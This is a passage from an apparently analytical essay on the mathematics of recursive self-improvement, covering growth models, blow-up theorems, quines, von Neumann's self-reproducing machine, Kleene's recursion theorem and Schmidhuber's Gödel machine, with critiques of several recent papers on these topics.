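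The computer scientist Yoshihiko Futamura worked out what happens if one applies a specialiser to interpreters. An interpreter runs a program by reading its instructions and carrying them out, so its input consists of the program and the program's data. Write S(p, a) for the result of specialising program p to the partial input a. The three Futamura projections are:

1. S(interpreter, program) is an interpreter that can run only one program and no longer has to read it. This is a compiled version of the program.
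2. S(S, interpreter) is a specialiser that works on only one interpreter. Given any program in that interpreter's language, it returns a compiled version, so it is a compiler.
3. S(S, S) is a specialiser that works only on the specialiser. Given any interpreter, it returns a compiler, so it is a generator of compilers.

The generator, G, returns S(S, p) for any program p. When given the specialiser S itself, G returns S(S, S), which is G again, so the process settles after three useful products.

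None of these products is a better specialiser, though. The generator produces a compiler more quickly than S would, but it produces the same compiler, because specialisation must not change what a program computes. The improvement therefore stops for much the same reason as it does with the ordinary compiler.

### Growing for ever without exploding

If a process has no resting point, it need not explode. Consider

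x(n+1) = x(n) + 1/x(n)

If each round adds 1/x to x, x never settles, because 1/x is never zero. Starting from 1, x goes to 2, 2.5, 2.9 and 3.24. It eventually passes every finite level, but its steps keep shrinking. Each round raises x² by 2 + 1/x², which is soon little more than 2, so after n rounds x is roughly the square root of 2n. It takes about 50 rounds to reach 10, about 5,000 to reach 100 and about 500,000 to reach 1,000.

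Each step in this process is smaller than the one before, so the gain is below 1 in every round, but there is no ceiling. This is possible because the gain rises towards 1. The second step is 50% of the first, the third is 80% of the second, and the fourth is 86% of the third. To guarantee a ceiling, the gain must stay below some fixed number less than 1, such as 0.99.

Ando (2025), in *When Your Own Output Becomes Your Training Data*, claims to prove that an AI agent that feeds its output back into its memory has no fixed point, or resting point, and grows without bound once it passes a threshold. In Ando's model, a random input and the agent's current memory determine a message, and an update rule then writes to the memory. Two conditions are supposed to rule out a fixed point: different random inputs must lead to different messages, and the rule must overwrite the same part of the memory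 in every round.

The proof works because fresh randomness keeps entering the memory. In Ando's smallest example, the memory is a single bit, and every round replaces it with the result of a new coin toss. The memory never comes to rest, but it also never grows or gets better at anything. Even its statistical distribution stays the same, with 0 and 1 equally likely in every round. The theorem also requires that what is written to the overwritten part depends on the message, a condition Ando leaves out. A rule that always wrote 0 there would satisfy the stated conditions, but a one-bit memory would then come to rest after one round.

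Ando's theorem on unbounded growth instead assumes that once the memory is larger than the threshold, every message contains at least a certain amount of information, and the update rule enlarges the memory by at least a fixed fraction of that amount. If the minimum growth is 5 units a round, the memory will grow by at least 1,000 units within 200 rounds. The theorem is correct, but its conclusion is little more than the assumed minimum growth added up over many rounds. It also guarantees only linear growth.

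The growth is also in memory rather than in any ability. Ando tested the model with a small language model on a laptop, feeding its text back to it ten times. When the program chose words at random according to the language model's probabilities, the text grew by about 22 tokens (words or parts of words) per round and reached 218. When it always chose the most probable word, the text levelled off at 9 tokens. Ando did not measure whether the longer text was better. He also shows that if the memory has a fixed maximum size, as a real language model's does, it fills up, loses its oldest contents and fills up again.

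Ando suggests turning off randomness as a kill switch. Doing so stopped the growth in this test, but a program that adds the same sentence to its memory in every round would grow forever without any randomness.

### Three growth regimes

So far we have counted rounds, and a round may take a minute or a year. To talk about dates, suppose x improves by a × x^p per year. The exponent p describes how much a better system speeds up further improvement. If x doubles, the rate of improvement is multiplied by 2^p, which is about 1.4 when p is 0.5, 2 when p is 1, and 4 when p is 2. In the table, x starts at 1 and a is 0.1, so growth begins at 10% a year in every row.

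| Exponent | Years to reach 2 | Years to reach 4 | Years to reach 8 | Years to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 8.3 | 20 | 36.6 | 612 |
| p = 1 | 6.9 | 13.9 | 20.8 | 69 |
| p = 2 | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 9.99 |

When p is below 1, the system keeps growing, but by a smaller percentage each year. With p = 0.5, the square root of x increases by 0.05 a year, so x = (1 + 0.05t)² after t years. Each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last. The system still adds more points each year, which may look like acceleration on a graph.

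When p equals 1, growth is exponential, with x = e^(0.1t). The proportional rate stays at 10%, and every doubling takes 6.9 years.

When p is above 1, the proportional rate rises, and the solution becomes infinite on a definite date. To find it, let y = x^(1−p), which is 1 divided by a positive power of x. By the chain rule,

dy/dt = (1 − p) × x^(−p) × a × x^p = −a(p − 1)

The powers of x cancel, so y falls at a constant rate from its starting value, x(0)^(1−p). It reaches zero at time

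T = x(0)^(1−p) / (a(p − 1))

When y is zero, x is infinite. For p = 2, y is 1/x. It starts at 1, falls by 0.1 a year and reaches zero after ten years. Successive doublings of x take 5 years, 2.5 years, 1.25 years and so on, so infinitely many of them fit into the ten years.

No real quantity becomes infinite, so some assumption of the model must fail before T. The formula is still useful, because it shows how much depends on a small difference in p. With p = 1.1, the blow-up comes after 100 years instead of ten. After ten years, x would be 2.87, compared with 2.72 for plain exponential growth. Someone with ten years of slightly noisy data could easily fail to distinguish a system heading for a blow-up from one that will grow by 10% a year forever.

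Acceleration doesn't always lead to a blow-up, either. Suppose a quantity starts at 2.7 and grows at first by 10% a year, and its growth rate also rises by 10% a year. The quantity reaches about 1,600 after 20 years and about 500 million after 30. Its growth keeps accelerating, but it is finite on every date. Under Cunningham and colleagues' definitions, this would be self-sustaining acceleration but not an intelligence explosion.

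A blow-up also requires rounds of improvement to become shorter without limit. Starting from 1, the process x(n+1) = x(n) + x(n)² grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, but it is finite after any number of rounds. If each round takes at least a day, it is also finite on every date.

### The assumptions behind a blow-up theorem

In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) try to turn these regimes into tests that laboratories and regulators could apply to real data. Their main theorem is that capability I blows up if, whenever it is above some threshold, it grows at a rate of at least a × I^p, with p above 1. They prove this by comparing capability with the solution to the equation above, because a quantity that always grows at least as fast as one that blows up must blow up no later.

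The crucial assumption is that the inequality holds at every level above the threshold, however high, and no measurement of present systems can establish this. Even if p was 1.5 between levels 10 and 20, it could be different at level 1,000.

Another gap in the theorem is that its conditions don't ensure that a system starting below the threshold ever reaches it. For example, a system that stays at level 1 forever satisfies an inequality that applies only above level 2. Jafari and colleagues also give the wrong blow-up date for this case. With p = 2, a = 0.1, a starting level of 1 and a threshold of 2, their formula puts the blow-up five years before the start. The calculation should assume that the system reaches the threshold and count from that moment. For a system that starts above the threshold, their date agrees with the formula for T.

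They have a more general result for ruling out a blow-up, which adds up the time the system needs to climb through each level of capability. Capability becomes infinite on some date if and only if the total time for all levels is finite. The total is infinite when p is at most 1 and a stays bounded. It is also infinite for the quantity whose growth rate rises by 10% a year, even though that quantity always accelerates.

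This test also shows that limited electrical power wouldn't be enough to prevent a blow-up in Jafari and colleagues' model. Power limits the rate of computing, but capability grows at that rate multiplied by a factor that depends on the system's current capability. If the factor grows as the square of capability, the model blows up even at constant power. They therefore add a condition on the factor to their theorem about physical limits.

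Their measure of capability makes the main theorem hard to apply. They calculate it from a system's error scores, or losses, on a set of benchmarks, each with a floor below which the loss supposedly cannot fall. Capability rises by one unit when the average ratio of loss to floor falls by a factor of about 2.7. If losses are now four times their floors, a system can gain at most the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39 units. If the floors are truly irreducible, capability on this scale has a maximum, and the inequality cannot hold at every higher level. That limit would apply only to the benchmarks, however, since a system could reach the floor on all of them and still improve at something else.

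The estimate of p also depends on where the capability scale starts. Jafari and colleagues set capability to zero on a reference date and propose to estimate p from how the rate of improvement changes with capability. If capability rises from 10 to 20 and the rate of improvement doubles, p is 1. If an earlier reference date added 100 to both values, capability would rise by only 9%, from 110 to 120, while the rate still doubled, and the estimate of p would be about 8. Moving the zero doesn't change whether a quantity eventually blows up, but it can greatly change the estimate of p from a finite stretch of data.

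### Improvements that take time to return

None of these growth equations includes the time an improvement takes to become useful in research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) adds this delay. The system in Burtsev's model is all of AI research and development, including the people. He measures its capability by how far the cost of a fixed set of tasks has fallen, on a logarithmic scale.

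A small rise in capability has two opposite effects. It makes AI more helpful in research, but it also uses up some of the easier discoveries, so that further progress becomes harder. Burtsev calls the possible increase in research productivity a, the share of it that survives testing, training and other bottlenecks χ, and the increase in difficulty σ. He then defines

R = χa/σ

For example, suppose a rise in capability could make research 6% more productive, but half of this benefit is lost and progress becomes 2% harder. Then R is 0.5 × 6/2 = 1.5. R plays the same role as the gain k, and the dividing line is again 1. Burtsev uses the term "recursive gain" for a alone.

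R measures how a small lead between two otherwise identical laboratories changes from one development cycle to the next. The lead grows if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1. Doubling the number of researchers in both laboratories speeds up progress but leaves R unchanged, because they also use up the easy discoveries faster. A laboratory can therefore progress quickly with R at 0.8 or slowly with R at 1.2.

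Progress just past the threshold can look ordinary. Suppose that R is 1.2, that an improvement takes half a year to produce better research, and that growing difficulty alone would shrink a lead by 10% a year. By Burtsev's approximate formula, the lead then grows by about 1.9% a year and takes 37 years to double, which would be hard to see on a graph of benchmark scores. Burtsev concludes that researchers would have to estimate the strength of the feedback and the growth in difficulty separately, over several development cycles.

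The delay also limits how fast a lead can grow. If research is extremely fast, a laboratory soon does everything its present tools allow and must wait for the next system. The lead grows by at most a factor of R during each delay. With R = 1.5 and a delay of half a year, it can grow at most 2.25-fold a year, however many researchers the laboratory employs. Cutting the delay to three months would raise the limit to about 5-fold. The reaction in the Chicago pile could double in two minutes with k at only 1.0006 because each round lasted a tenth of a second.

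A fixed delay rules out a finite-time blow-up in this model. Over the next half-year, the feedback depends only on capability half a year earlier, which was finite, so capability stays finite throughout that period. The same argument then applies to each later half-year. Jafari and colleagues' inequality allows a blow-up because it has no delay.

Burtsev also simulates four strengths of feedback. He places AGI halfway to a fixed frontier of capability. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is far beyond human ability, is 80% of the way there. The highest values of R in this table follow from his formula.

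| Possible feedback, a | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 |

These dates are not forecasts, because Burtsev chose the baseline so that AGI arrives in 2050, roughly in line with surveys of experts, and had no measurements for setting the strength of the feedback or the growth in difficulty. The comparison between rows is more informative. Feedback that never comes near the dividing line still brings ASI forward by 22 years. With a = 3, R rises barely above 1 and drops below it again well before AGI, yet ASI arrives about 71 years early. As with the sum d/(1 − k), a good deal of improvement can come from feedback too weak to sustain itself.

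R falls towards zero at the end of every simulation because Burtsev assumes that progress becomes infinitely hard near a fixed frontier. He regards the frontier as a property of one research paradigm and says a new kind of model could move it and start another period of amplification.

A group of laboratories may also cross the dividing line when no single member has. If an improvement worth 1 unit at either of two laboratories later brings 0.7 units at the same laboratory and 0.5 at the other, which copies or buys what it can, neither could sustain amplification alone, since 0.7 is below 1, but together they turn 1 unit into 1.2. In one of Burtsev's simulations, three laboratories of this kind that share their advances freely go from AGI to ASI in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for three closed laboratories, although the sharing laboratories put 20% less effort into research and their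 improvements take longer to return. If the real feedback works like this, Hall was right that trade could serve a self-improving AI better than isolation, and measuring R inside one company would leave out part of the feedback.

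## Programs that contain their own description

In the equations so far, the improvement step F takes a system x and returns its successor. A program that applies F to itself needs its own code as input, but it may seem impossible for any system to contain a complete description of itself. A perfectly detailed map of England painted on an English field would have to show the field with the map on it, the smaller map on that map, and so on without end. Likewise, a program of 1,000 characters can't store a copy of all 1,000 and still have room for the instructions that use the copy.

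In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann described a similar worry about machines that build other machines. It seems that the builder must contain a complete description of its product, as well as the equipment to read that description and build from it. The builder would then always be more complicated than its product, so each generation would be simpler than the last. Yet living things reproduce without becoming simpler, and they have become more complex over the course of evolution.

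### One text used twice

For programs, one line of code is enough to answer the worry about the endless regress, though a simple print command won't work. In the programming language Python, `print("hello")` prints the word hello. No program of this form can print itself, because its output is always nine characters shorter than the program, which also includes the word print, two brackets and two quotation marks. Adding text between the quotation marks lengthens the program and its output by the same amount.

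The solution is to give the text a name and then refer to it by that name. In Python, `s = '...'` gives the name s to whatever text stands between the quotation marks. After that, `repr(s)` produces the text complete with its quotation marks, and `exec(s)` runs the text as a program. We can now aim for a program with three parts:

1. the characters `s = `
2. some text in quotation marks
3. the characters `; exec(s)`

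This command prints the three parts in order:

`print("s = " + repr(s) + "; exec(s)")`

The command works for a text of any length, because it contains only the name of the text. It can therefore print a text that is the command itself. Putting the command between the quotation marks in part 2 gives the finished program:

`s = 'print("s = " + repr(s) + "; exec(s)")'; exec(s)`

When the program runs, `exec(s)` carries out the command stored in `s`. That command prints `s = `, then the stored text in its quotation marks, then `; exec(s)`. The output matches the program's code exactly. Programmers call a program that prints its own code a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine.

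The program uses the text in quotation marks in two ways. `exec(s)` runs it as instructions, while `repr(s)` copies it as data, whatever it means. The program contains a description of one part of itself and a rule for producing the rest. It never contains a finished copy of itself, so there is no copy within the copy.

The quine still depends on Python, which supplies `print`, `repr` and `exec`. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) makes the same point about copying a file, which works only because the operating system supplies a copy command. A program that relies more on its surroundings can be shorter, but it has less machinery of its own to improve.

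### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

Von Neumann applied the same idea to physical machines. He imagined a reservoir in which about a dozen kinds of elementary part float in large numbers, and a machine that assembles other machines from them. It has three components:

- The constructor, A, reads an instruction that describes some machine and builds that machine from the floating parts.
- The copier, B, makes a copy of any instruction without interpreting it.
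- The controller, C, starts A, then starts B, puts the copied instruction into the newly built machine and releases it.

The three components together form D. An engineer can write an instruction that describes D and insert it into D. When the machine runs, A builds another D, B copies the instruction, and C puts the copy into the new D. The result is a second machine exactly like the first, including the instruction.

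The instruction describes only D. It doesn't need to describe itself, because B copies it. The design also isn't circular, because D is complete before anyone writes the instruction, and inserting the instruction doesn't alter D.

| Role | Von Neumann's machine | Quine |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Instruction for building D | Text in quotation marks |
| Following the description | Constructor A | `exec(s)` |
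| Copying the description | Copier B | `repr(s)` |
| Putting the results together | Controller C | `print` and the plus signs |

Zhang and colleagues draw a similar correspondence for a slightly different quine. The match is loose, since a quine prints text while the machine assembles solid parts, but both use one description in two ways.

The physicist Erwin Schrödinger did not make this separation in his 1944 book *What Is Life?*, where he called chromosomes "architect's plan and builder's craft in one". The biologist Sydney Brenner, quoted in the lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, says Schrödinger was wrong because the code contains only a description of the builder. In *Who Needs Genomes?*, McMullin, Taylor and von Kamp call von Neumann's designs strikingly prescient given what biologists later learned about DNA. They add that the specific benefits of reproducing from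 a stored description are still in question. For example, a machine might instead copy its own body by examining it part by part.

Because of this separation, a successor built from a description inherits only the improvements that are in the description. Suppose we add `; print(4)` at the end of the quine, outside the quotation marks. The program now prints the old quine and then 4, but the quine it printed doesn't print 4. If we also add the same command at the end of the text inside the quotation marks, the program prints its complete new code and then 4, and so does the program it prints.

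Von Neumann showed the same for his machine. If the instruction describes D and another device F, the machine reproduces itself and also builds F. If an accident changes the description of F, the next generation will still reproduce but will make the altered device. He compared this to a non-lethal mutation. But an accident in the description of A, B or C would usually leave the offspring unable to reproduce.

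### The critical size

This design illustrates von Neumann's claim that machines must exceed a critical size to build others at least as complicated as themselves, and that smaller machines can build only simpler ones. A constructor of fixed size can build something larger than itself because a larger instruction supplies the extra complexity. The difficulty for a self-improving system is therefore obtaining a better instruction, and the only source of new instructions in von Neumann's scheme is random alteration.

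He never defined complication exactly. His nearest attempt, which Zhang and colleagues quote, was "the potentiality to do things". In lectures in 1949, he guessed that the minimum would be millions of parts. The number depends heavily on what counts as a part, and he acknowledged that a single kind of part would be enough if it were given enough abilities. With Python's commands as the parts, the self-reproducing program above needs only 52 characters.

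Von Neumann's machine proves that offspring can be at least as complex as their parents, but not that they will become more complex. The quine produces exactly the same program in every generation. Zhang and colleagues also cite self-reproducing loops, patterns in a simulated grid that are far simpler than von Neumann's machine because they can't build arbitrary machines. A system therefore needs much less to copy itself than to build something better.

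### Kleene's theorem

A quine prints its code, but a program could do anything else with it. Kleene's second recursion theorem, from 1938, makes this exact. Let p be any program with two inputs, the code of some program q and some data y. Then there is a program e with only one input such that, for every y,

e(y) = p(e, y)

The program e does the same thing with input y as p does with two inputs, e's own code and y. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) describes the theorem as a program transformation because it turns the two-input program p into the one-input program e.

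If p prints q and ignores y, then e is a quine. If p checks whether q and y are identical, then e recognises its own code. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* also uses the theorem to compute factorials. In that example, p returns 1 if y is 0, and otherwise returns y times the result of running q on y − 1. The program p doesn't refer to itself and runs whatever code it receives, but e runs its own code, so e(3) = 3 × e(2) = 3 × 2 × e(1) = 3 × 2 × 1 × e(0) = 6.

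The proof uses the specialiser from the Futamura projections, where S(p, a) is p with the input a built in, though here the result need not be any faster. Now define a program g that takes some code u and some data y:

g(u, y) = p(S(u, u), y)

Let e be S(g, g), which is g with its own code built in. Running e on y is the same as running g on g and y, so

e(y) = g(g, y) = p(S(g, g), y) = p(e, y)

S(g, g) uses the same trick as the quine, since the code of g is both the program to run and its data.

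The logician Hartley Rogers gave another form of the theorem, which concerns the program fixed points described earlier. For any mechanical procedure f that turns every program into some program, there is a program e that behaves exactly like f(e). This follows from Kleene's form if p applies f to the code it receives and runs the result on y. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) sums it up as "Every computable syntactic program transformation has a semantic fixed point". The fixed point is semantic because e and f(e) must behave the same but can differ in their text.

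### Why this fixed point is not a resting point

Suppose F turns a program that returns a number into one that returns that number plus 1. Applying F repeatedly to a program that returns 5 gives programs that return 6, 7, 8 and so on, and the sequence never settles. Rogers's form of the recursion theorem still guarantees a fixed point, a program that behaves the same after F transforms it. If that program returned a number, the number would have to equal itself plus 1, which is impossible, so the program must run forever. The sequence that starts at 5 never reaches this fixed point.

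By contrast, every program is a program fixed point of a correct optimising compiler, even a slow program that the compiler can still make much faster.

Kleene's theorem therefore guarantees a program that can use its own source code, but whether a rewrite helps, and whether a sequence of rewrites continues or stops, depends on p. If p deletes the last character of the code, the successor of e probably won't run, and the sequence ends there. If p outputs the code unchanged, the sequence repeats one program forever. If p adds 1 to a version number stored in the code, every round produces a new program, but none is better.

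### Simulating oneself for a limited time

If p simulates the code it receives for at most T steps and then reports what happened, Kleene's theorem turns p into a program that simulates the first T steps of its own run. Zhang and colleagues take the name "introspection" for such a program from Nigel Cutland, who wrote a textbook on computability. The word does not imply consciousness here.

They say the simulation needs a limit because it might otherwise never finish, and Rogers's form requires a procedure that always returns a program. Kleene's form has no such requirement, but without a limit it gives a useless program. Like a quine, the program avoids an endless regress in storage, but it would never produce an answer because it would start to simulate itself, the simulated copy would do the same, and so on.

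With a limit, the nesting ends. Suppose T is 1,000 and simulating one step takes ten real steps. In its 1,000 steps, the simulated copy can simulate at most 100 steps of a further copy, which can simulate ten steps of another, which can simulate one. The outermost program finishes after a little over 10,000 steps.

The program has then simulated only the first 1,000 of those steps, so it has not computed how its own run ends. No program could do better, because a program that always computed its own answer in advance could return a different one. For example, let p return 1 if the code it receives returns 0 within T steps, and return 0 otherwise. The resulting program returns 0, but only after more than T steps, so its simulation of itself stops before reaching the answer.

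A program can still simulate a complete run on an input that takes fewer steps. For example, it could test a new sorting routine on short lists, but it would need some other reason to trust the routine on lists too long to simulate.

### A self-improving program in three parts

Zhang and colleagues build a self-improving program on this basis. A simulator runs the program's own code for at most T steps and records what happens. An evaluator turns the record into a verdict, such as a score. A modifier then uses the verdict to rewrite the code for the next round. Each component must always finish. For a sorting program, the evaluator might count how many test lists the program sorted within 10,000 steps, and the modifier might try another routine if the count was low.

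Kleene's form of the theorem guarantees that this program exists if p simulates, evaluates and modifies the code it receives and outputs the result. Zhang and colleagues use Rogers's form instead, so in their formula the program behaves the same as its modified version, which is not what they want. Their description in words fits Kleene's form, so the mistake is easy to repair, but it shows how easily one can confuse a program that rewrites itself with one whose behavior stays the same when it is rewritten.

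Zhang and colleagues point out that no evaluator can correctly judge every possible rewrite, so theirs considers only what happens within the time limit. If the limit were 10,000 steps, a rewrite that worked until then and crashed on the next step would pass. They argue that the design becomes equivalent to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine if the evaluator accepts only proofs and the modifier searches for them. The Gödel machine is a program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

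### What the completeness theorem proves

Each program in this design consists of a body and a description of that body. The body contains the code that runs the loop, the settings that select the evaluator, modifier and time limit, and a payload, which can be anything. Whenever the modifier changes the body, it also writes a new description to match. Zhang and colleagues claim that these programs have a property they call completeness, which means that any of them can reach every possible piece of code in a finite number of rounds, and that every program before the last can still modify itself.

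The proof uses an evaluator that approves everything and a modifier that tries every possible payload, shorter ones first, until one contains the desired code. Another modifier then outputs that code. The number of rounds is finite but can be extremely large. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, there are 10^200 payloads of 100 characters.

A more serious problem is that the proof uses an evaluator and modifier chosen to produce the target code. A real program has its own evaluator and modifier, which determine every later step. If the modifier always returns the code unchanged, the program never reaches any other code. The theorem is therefore false as a claim about every program of this design. The proof shows only that for any piece of code, some modifier leads to it, and a modifier that just outputs that code does so in one round.

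The same gap affects their conclusion about safety. They argue that no safety rule inside a program can be permanent, because some path rewrites any given part of the code, and that people must therefore enforce such rules from outside. But if a program's modifier never changes the rule or itself, every successor keeps both. Outside enforcement is still sensible if the modifier is a language model, because nobody can currently prove which parts of the code the model will leave unchanged.

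### What the necessity theorem assumes

Zhang and colleagues also argue the converse, that a system able to make any edit to any part of its code needs this architecture. They assume that the system isn't given its own code from outside and that it computes its edits rather than changing at random. They consider the edit that changes nothing. To produce the successor, the system must write out all of its own code, and a finite system can do that only by expanding a stored description, as a quine does.

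This argument works for a system that writes its successor from scratch, but a program can also edit itself in place. If it can overwrite any location in its own memory, it can change location 500 without a description of the other locations. It can also leave itself unchanged by doing nothing.

A program can also read its own code from a file. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the code then comes from outside, so the system isn't self-contained and the theorem doesn't apply. Whether the file counts as outside help depends on whether the system includes the computer or only the program.

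### The conjectured introspection threshold

Zhang and colleagues present self-simulation as the counterpart of von Neumann's critical size. Informally, they claim that AI systems have a critical level of self-modelling. Below that level, errors build up and improvement stalls or reverses, while at or above it every round increases capability. Their more cautious version, the introspection threshold conjecture, is that a system in their formal model can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with the architecture described above. They acknowledge that this wouldn't guarantee better performance.

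The informal version doesn't follow from the theorems. A program can have a complete description of itself, an evaluator that approves everything and a modifier that only raises its version number. Such a program has the required architecture but never improves. The theorems also have no degrees of self-modelling, and so no critical level, because a program either has the architecture or lacks it.

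The cautious version doesn't follow either. The conjecture covers any system that keeps modifying itself, but the necessity theorem applies only to those that can edit every part of themselves. A program could spend years improving one table in its memory while the rest stayed fixed. Sunehag's catalogue program even became better at making the next improvement, and it needed only an index of the catalogue, not a description of its own code.

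An incomplete self-description might still limit how far a system can improve, just as the smith's other tasks limited what a better hammer could achieve. Each system's limit would depend on the parts it can't change, and wouldn't be a threshold at which degradation turns into sustained improvement.

### How much access language models have to themselves

Zhang and colleagues also review experiments on whether current language models can model, simulate, evaluate and modify themselves. They find partial abilities, which they call quasi-introspection, but no evidence that any model meets their formal definition.

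The results on self-prediction conflict. Binder and colleagues found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict it, which suggests that the first had access to information about itself that the second lacked. Song and colleagues tested 21 models on their judgements of language and found no such advantage. A model might also produce statements of uncertainty only because people use those words in similar passages of its training text.

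The evidence that systems can evaluate and modify themselves is also mixed. Larger models are better at judging whether their answers are right, but reflecting on an answer sometimes reinforces an error. Systems that criticise and revise their own output usually stop improving after a few rounds. The Gödel Agent program can rewrite its own scaffold but not the language model that the scaffold calls.

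Zhang and colleagues suggest several reasons for these limits. Nobody has shown that a deployed model can read and control its own weights, and the weights are far too large to fit into the text it can process at once. A model also performs only a fixed number of processing stages for each token, too few to simulate a long computation. It can compute for longer by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back, but it reads only its own text this way, not its weights.

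These limits apply to a model on its own and may be less important in a larger system. Suppose a laboratory gives an AI agent the file of its own weights, a computer on which to run copies, and a set of test problems. The agent can run a copy to see how it behaves, which is more accurate than any prediction. It doesn't have to read all the weights at once or understand how they work. The file is outside help under Zhang and colleagues' definition, but many useful loops would fall below the threshold by that standard.

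A program can also have complete access to its own code without understanding any of it, and a quine is an example. The self-modelling objection known as the Munchausen obstacle is about understanding, so Kleene's theorem doesn't answer it.

### Better successors without a self-model

Evolution is the most obvious case of offspring becoming more complex even though no parent had a model of itself. Zhang and colleagues exclude it by assuming that a system computes its own edits, and they group blind mutation with the decline that von Neumann described for machines below a critical size. But von Neumann introduced mutation as a change that a machine above that size could survive and pass on. Zhang and colleagues themselves say elsewhere in their paper that mutation and inheritance can build more sophisticated machines.

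An organism copies its genes without simulating or evaluating them. The genes may not even be a complete description of the organism. Von Neumann thought they probably contained only "general pointers, general cues". Evaluation happens in the environment, where some variants leave more offspring than others.

Suppose one random change in 1,000 improves a program. Among 10,000 altered copies, about ten will be better than the original, and if only those ten are kept, the next round starts from better programs. This process needs copying, variation and an evaluator that can recognise the better copies. A program with some knowledge of its own workings might choose changes that help one time in ten, and could then find ten improvements in 100 trials instead of 10,000. On this view, a program can improve without a self-model, but having one reduces the number of trials needed, perhaps by a very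 large factor.

Evolution is weaker evidence for recursive self-improvement, because a species can become more complex without becoming better at evolving. The evaluator in evolution is also outside the organism, so evolution counts as self-improvement only if the system includes the environment.

Language model training also shows that a builder need not already contain everything in its product, contrary to the original worry. A training program specifies how to adjust billions of weights, but their final values also depend on the training data. The program can be tiny compared with the model it produces. A language model that finds a better way to train can therefore help produce a better successor without containing a description of its own weights or the successor's.

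## Whether a system can prove that its own rewrite is an improvement

A program that has its own source code can work out some of the effects of a rewrite before making it. Mathematical proof is the strictest evaluator, because a valid proof from true axioms can't lead to a false conclusion. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a machine that uses proof as its only evaluator. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose theorems on self-referring formulas inspired the design and limit what it can do.

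### The parts of a Gödel machine

The machine starts with four main parts:

- The policy deals with the outside world. It can be any ordinary learning program, and it need not be a good one.
- The axioms are the statements from which proofs may start. They describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory, which program the machine contains at the start, what its designers know about the environment, and the usual rules of arithmetic and probability. They also define the utility function, which is the number that the machine should make as large as possible, such as the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life.
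- The proof searcher writes candidate replacement programs and looks for proofs that they are useful.
- The checking routine compares the last line of each proof with a fixed pattern, the target theorem. If they match, it hands control to the replacement program.

One axiom might state that a robot's total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1. The axioms can include the machine's entire initial program without circularity, for the same reason that a quine can print its own source code. The searcher can't write an invalid proof, because it can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording what some part of the memory contains at that moment.

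The target theorem has the form

u(switch at time t) > u(don't switch at time t)

where u is the utility function. If the machine doesn't switch, it continues with its present policy and keeps searching for other rewrites. The theorem names a time because the machine also needs time to check the proof and make the change.

Schmidhuber's searcher tries every possible proof-writing program and gives each a share of the running time, with much smaller shares for longer programs. He proves that this takes at most a constant factor longer than the best proof-writing program would take alone. But the constant can be enormous. If there are 64 possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets about one step in every 10^36. On a computer that performs a billion billion steps a second, its first step would come after about 40 billion years. The machine may replace its searcher with a faster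 one, but it must first use the slow searcher to prove that the replacement is worthwhile.

### What one theorem covers

Schmidhuber gives the example of a machine that earns the highest possible reward by pressing a lever repeatedly, but whose initial policy begins with a long, unrewarding set-up phase. Suppose each press earns 1 point, the machine has a million steps left, and it has found a rewrite that takes 1,000 steps to install and then presses the lever at every step. Switching is worth 999,000 points. But if the searcher would find a rewrite 50 steps later that takes only 100 steps to install, not switching is worth 999,850 points. The target theorem for the first rewrite is then false, so a machine with true axioms can't prove it.

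Schmidhuber calls a rewrite that passes this test "globally optimal" because the comparison already accounts for every rewrite the machine would find by waiting. But the rewrite is optimal only relative to the machine's current utility function, axioms and searcher. The comparison leaves out any rewrite that the searcher would need longer than the machine's lifetime to find, even one worth a thousand times more. A Gödel machine could therefore make a globally optimal rewrite and still be much worse than a program written by a competent engineer.

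The same theorem covers all the higher levels of self-improvement, because u counts everything that happens after the switch, including all later rewrites. The machine therefore doesn't need a second proof that the rewrite makes it better at finding rewrites, a third that it makes it better at improving that ability, and so on. Suppose that deleting the proof searcher would free some memory and add 500 points, but would also prevent later rewrites worth 2,000 points. The theorem for this deletion is false. Near the end of the machine's lifetime, when no time remains for further rewrites, the same deletion might be the best choice, and the machine could prove it.

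Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction. But consistent axioms can still be false. If a robot's axioms put its battery life at ten hours but the battery lasts only two, the robot could prove that a rewrite is useful and then run out of power halfway through the work. The axioms must also be true, and no proof can establish that for statements about the outside world.

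Schmidhuber also allows a weaker target theorem, with ≥ in place of >. The machine may then make any change it can prove does no harm. This makes proofs easier to find, but also allows the machine to switch back and forth between two equally good programs if the switching itself does no harm.

### When the machine finds no proof

A Gödel machine rewrites itself only after finding a proof that the rewrite is useful, so it may run for its whole lifetime without changing its original design, even if that design is poor. One possible reason is that no proof exists. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system with computable axioms and enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the statement that a particular rewrite is useful may be one of them. A more ordinary reason is that even the shortest proof is too long to find.

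Schmidhuber thinks these limits shouldn't worry us, because if nobody can prove that a rewrite is useful, "then humans cannot do much either". But people often adopt improvements without proof. An engineer who times two versions of a program on 10,000 typical inputs will keep the faster one, even if it is slower on some rare input.

Rice's theorem sets another limit, which is easy to exaggerate. It concerns what programs do rather than how their code is written. If some programs have a given property of behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it has that property.

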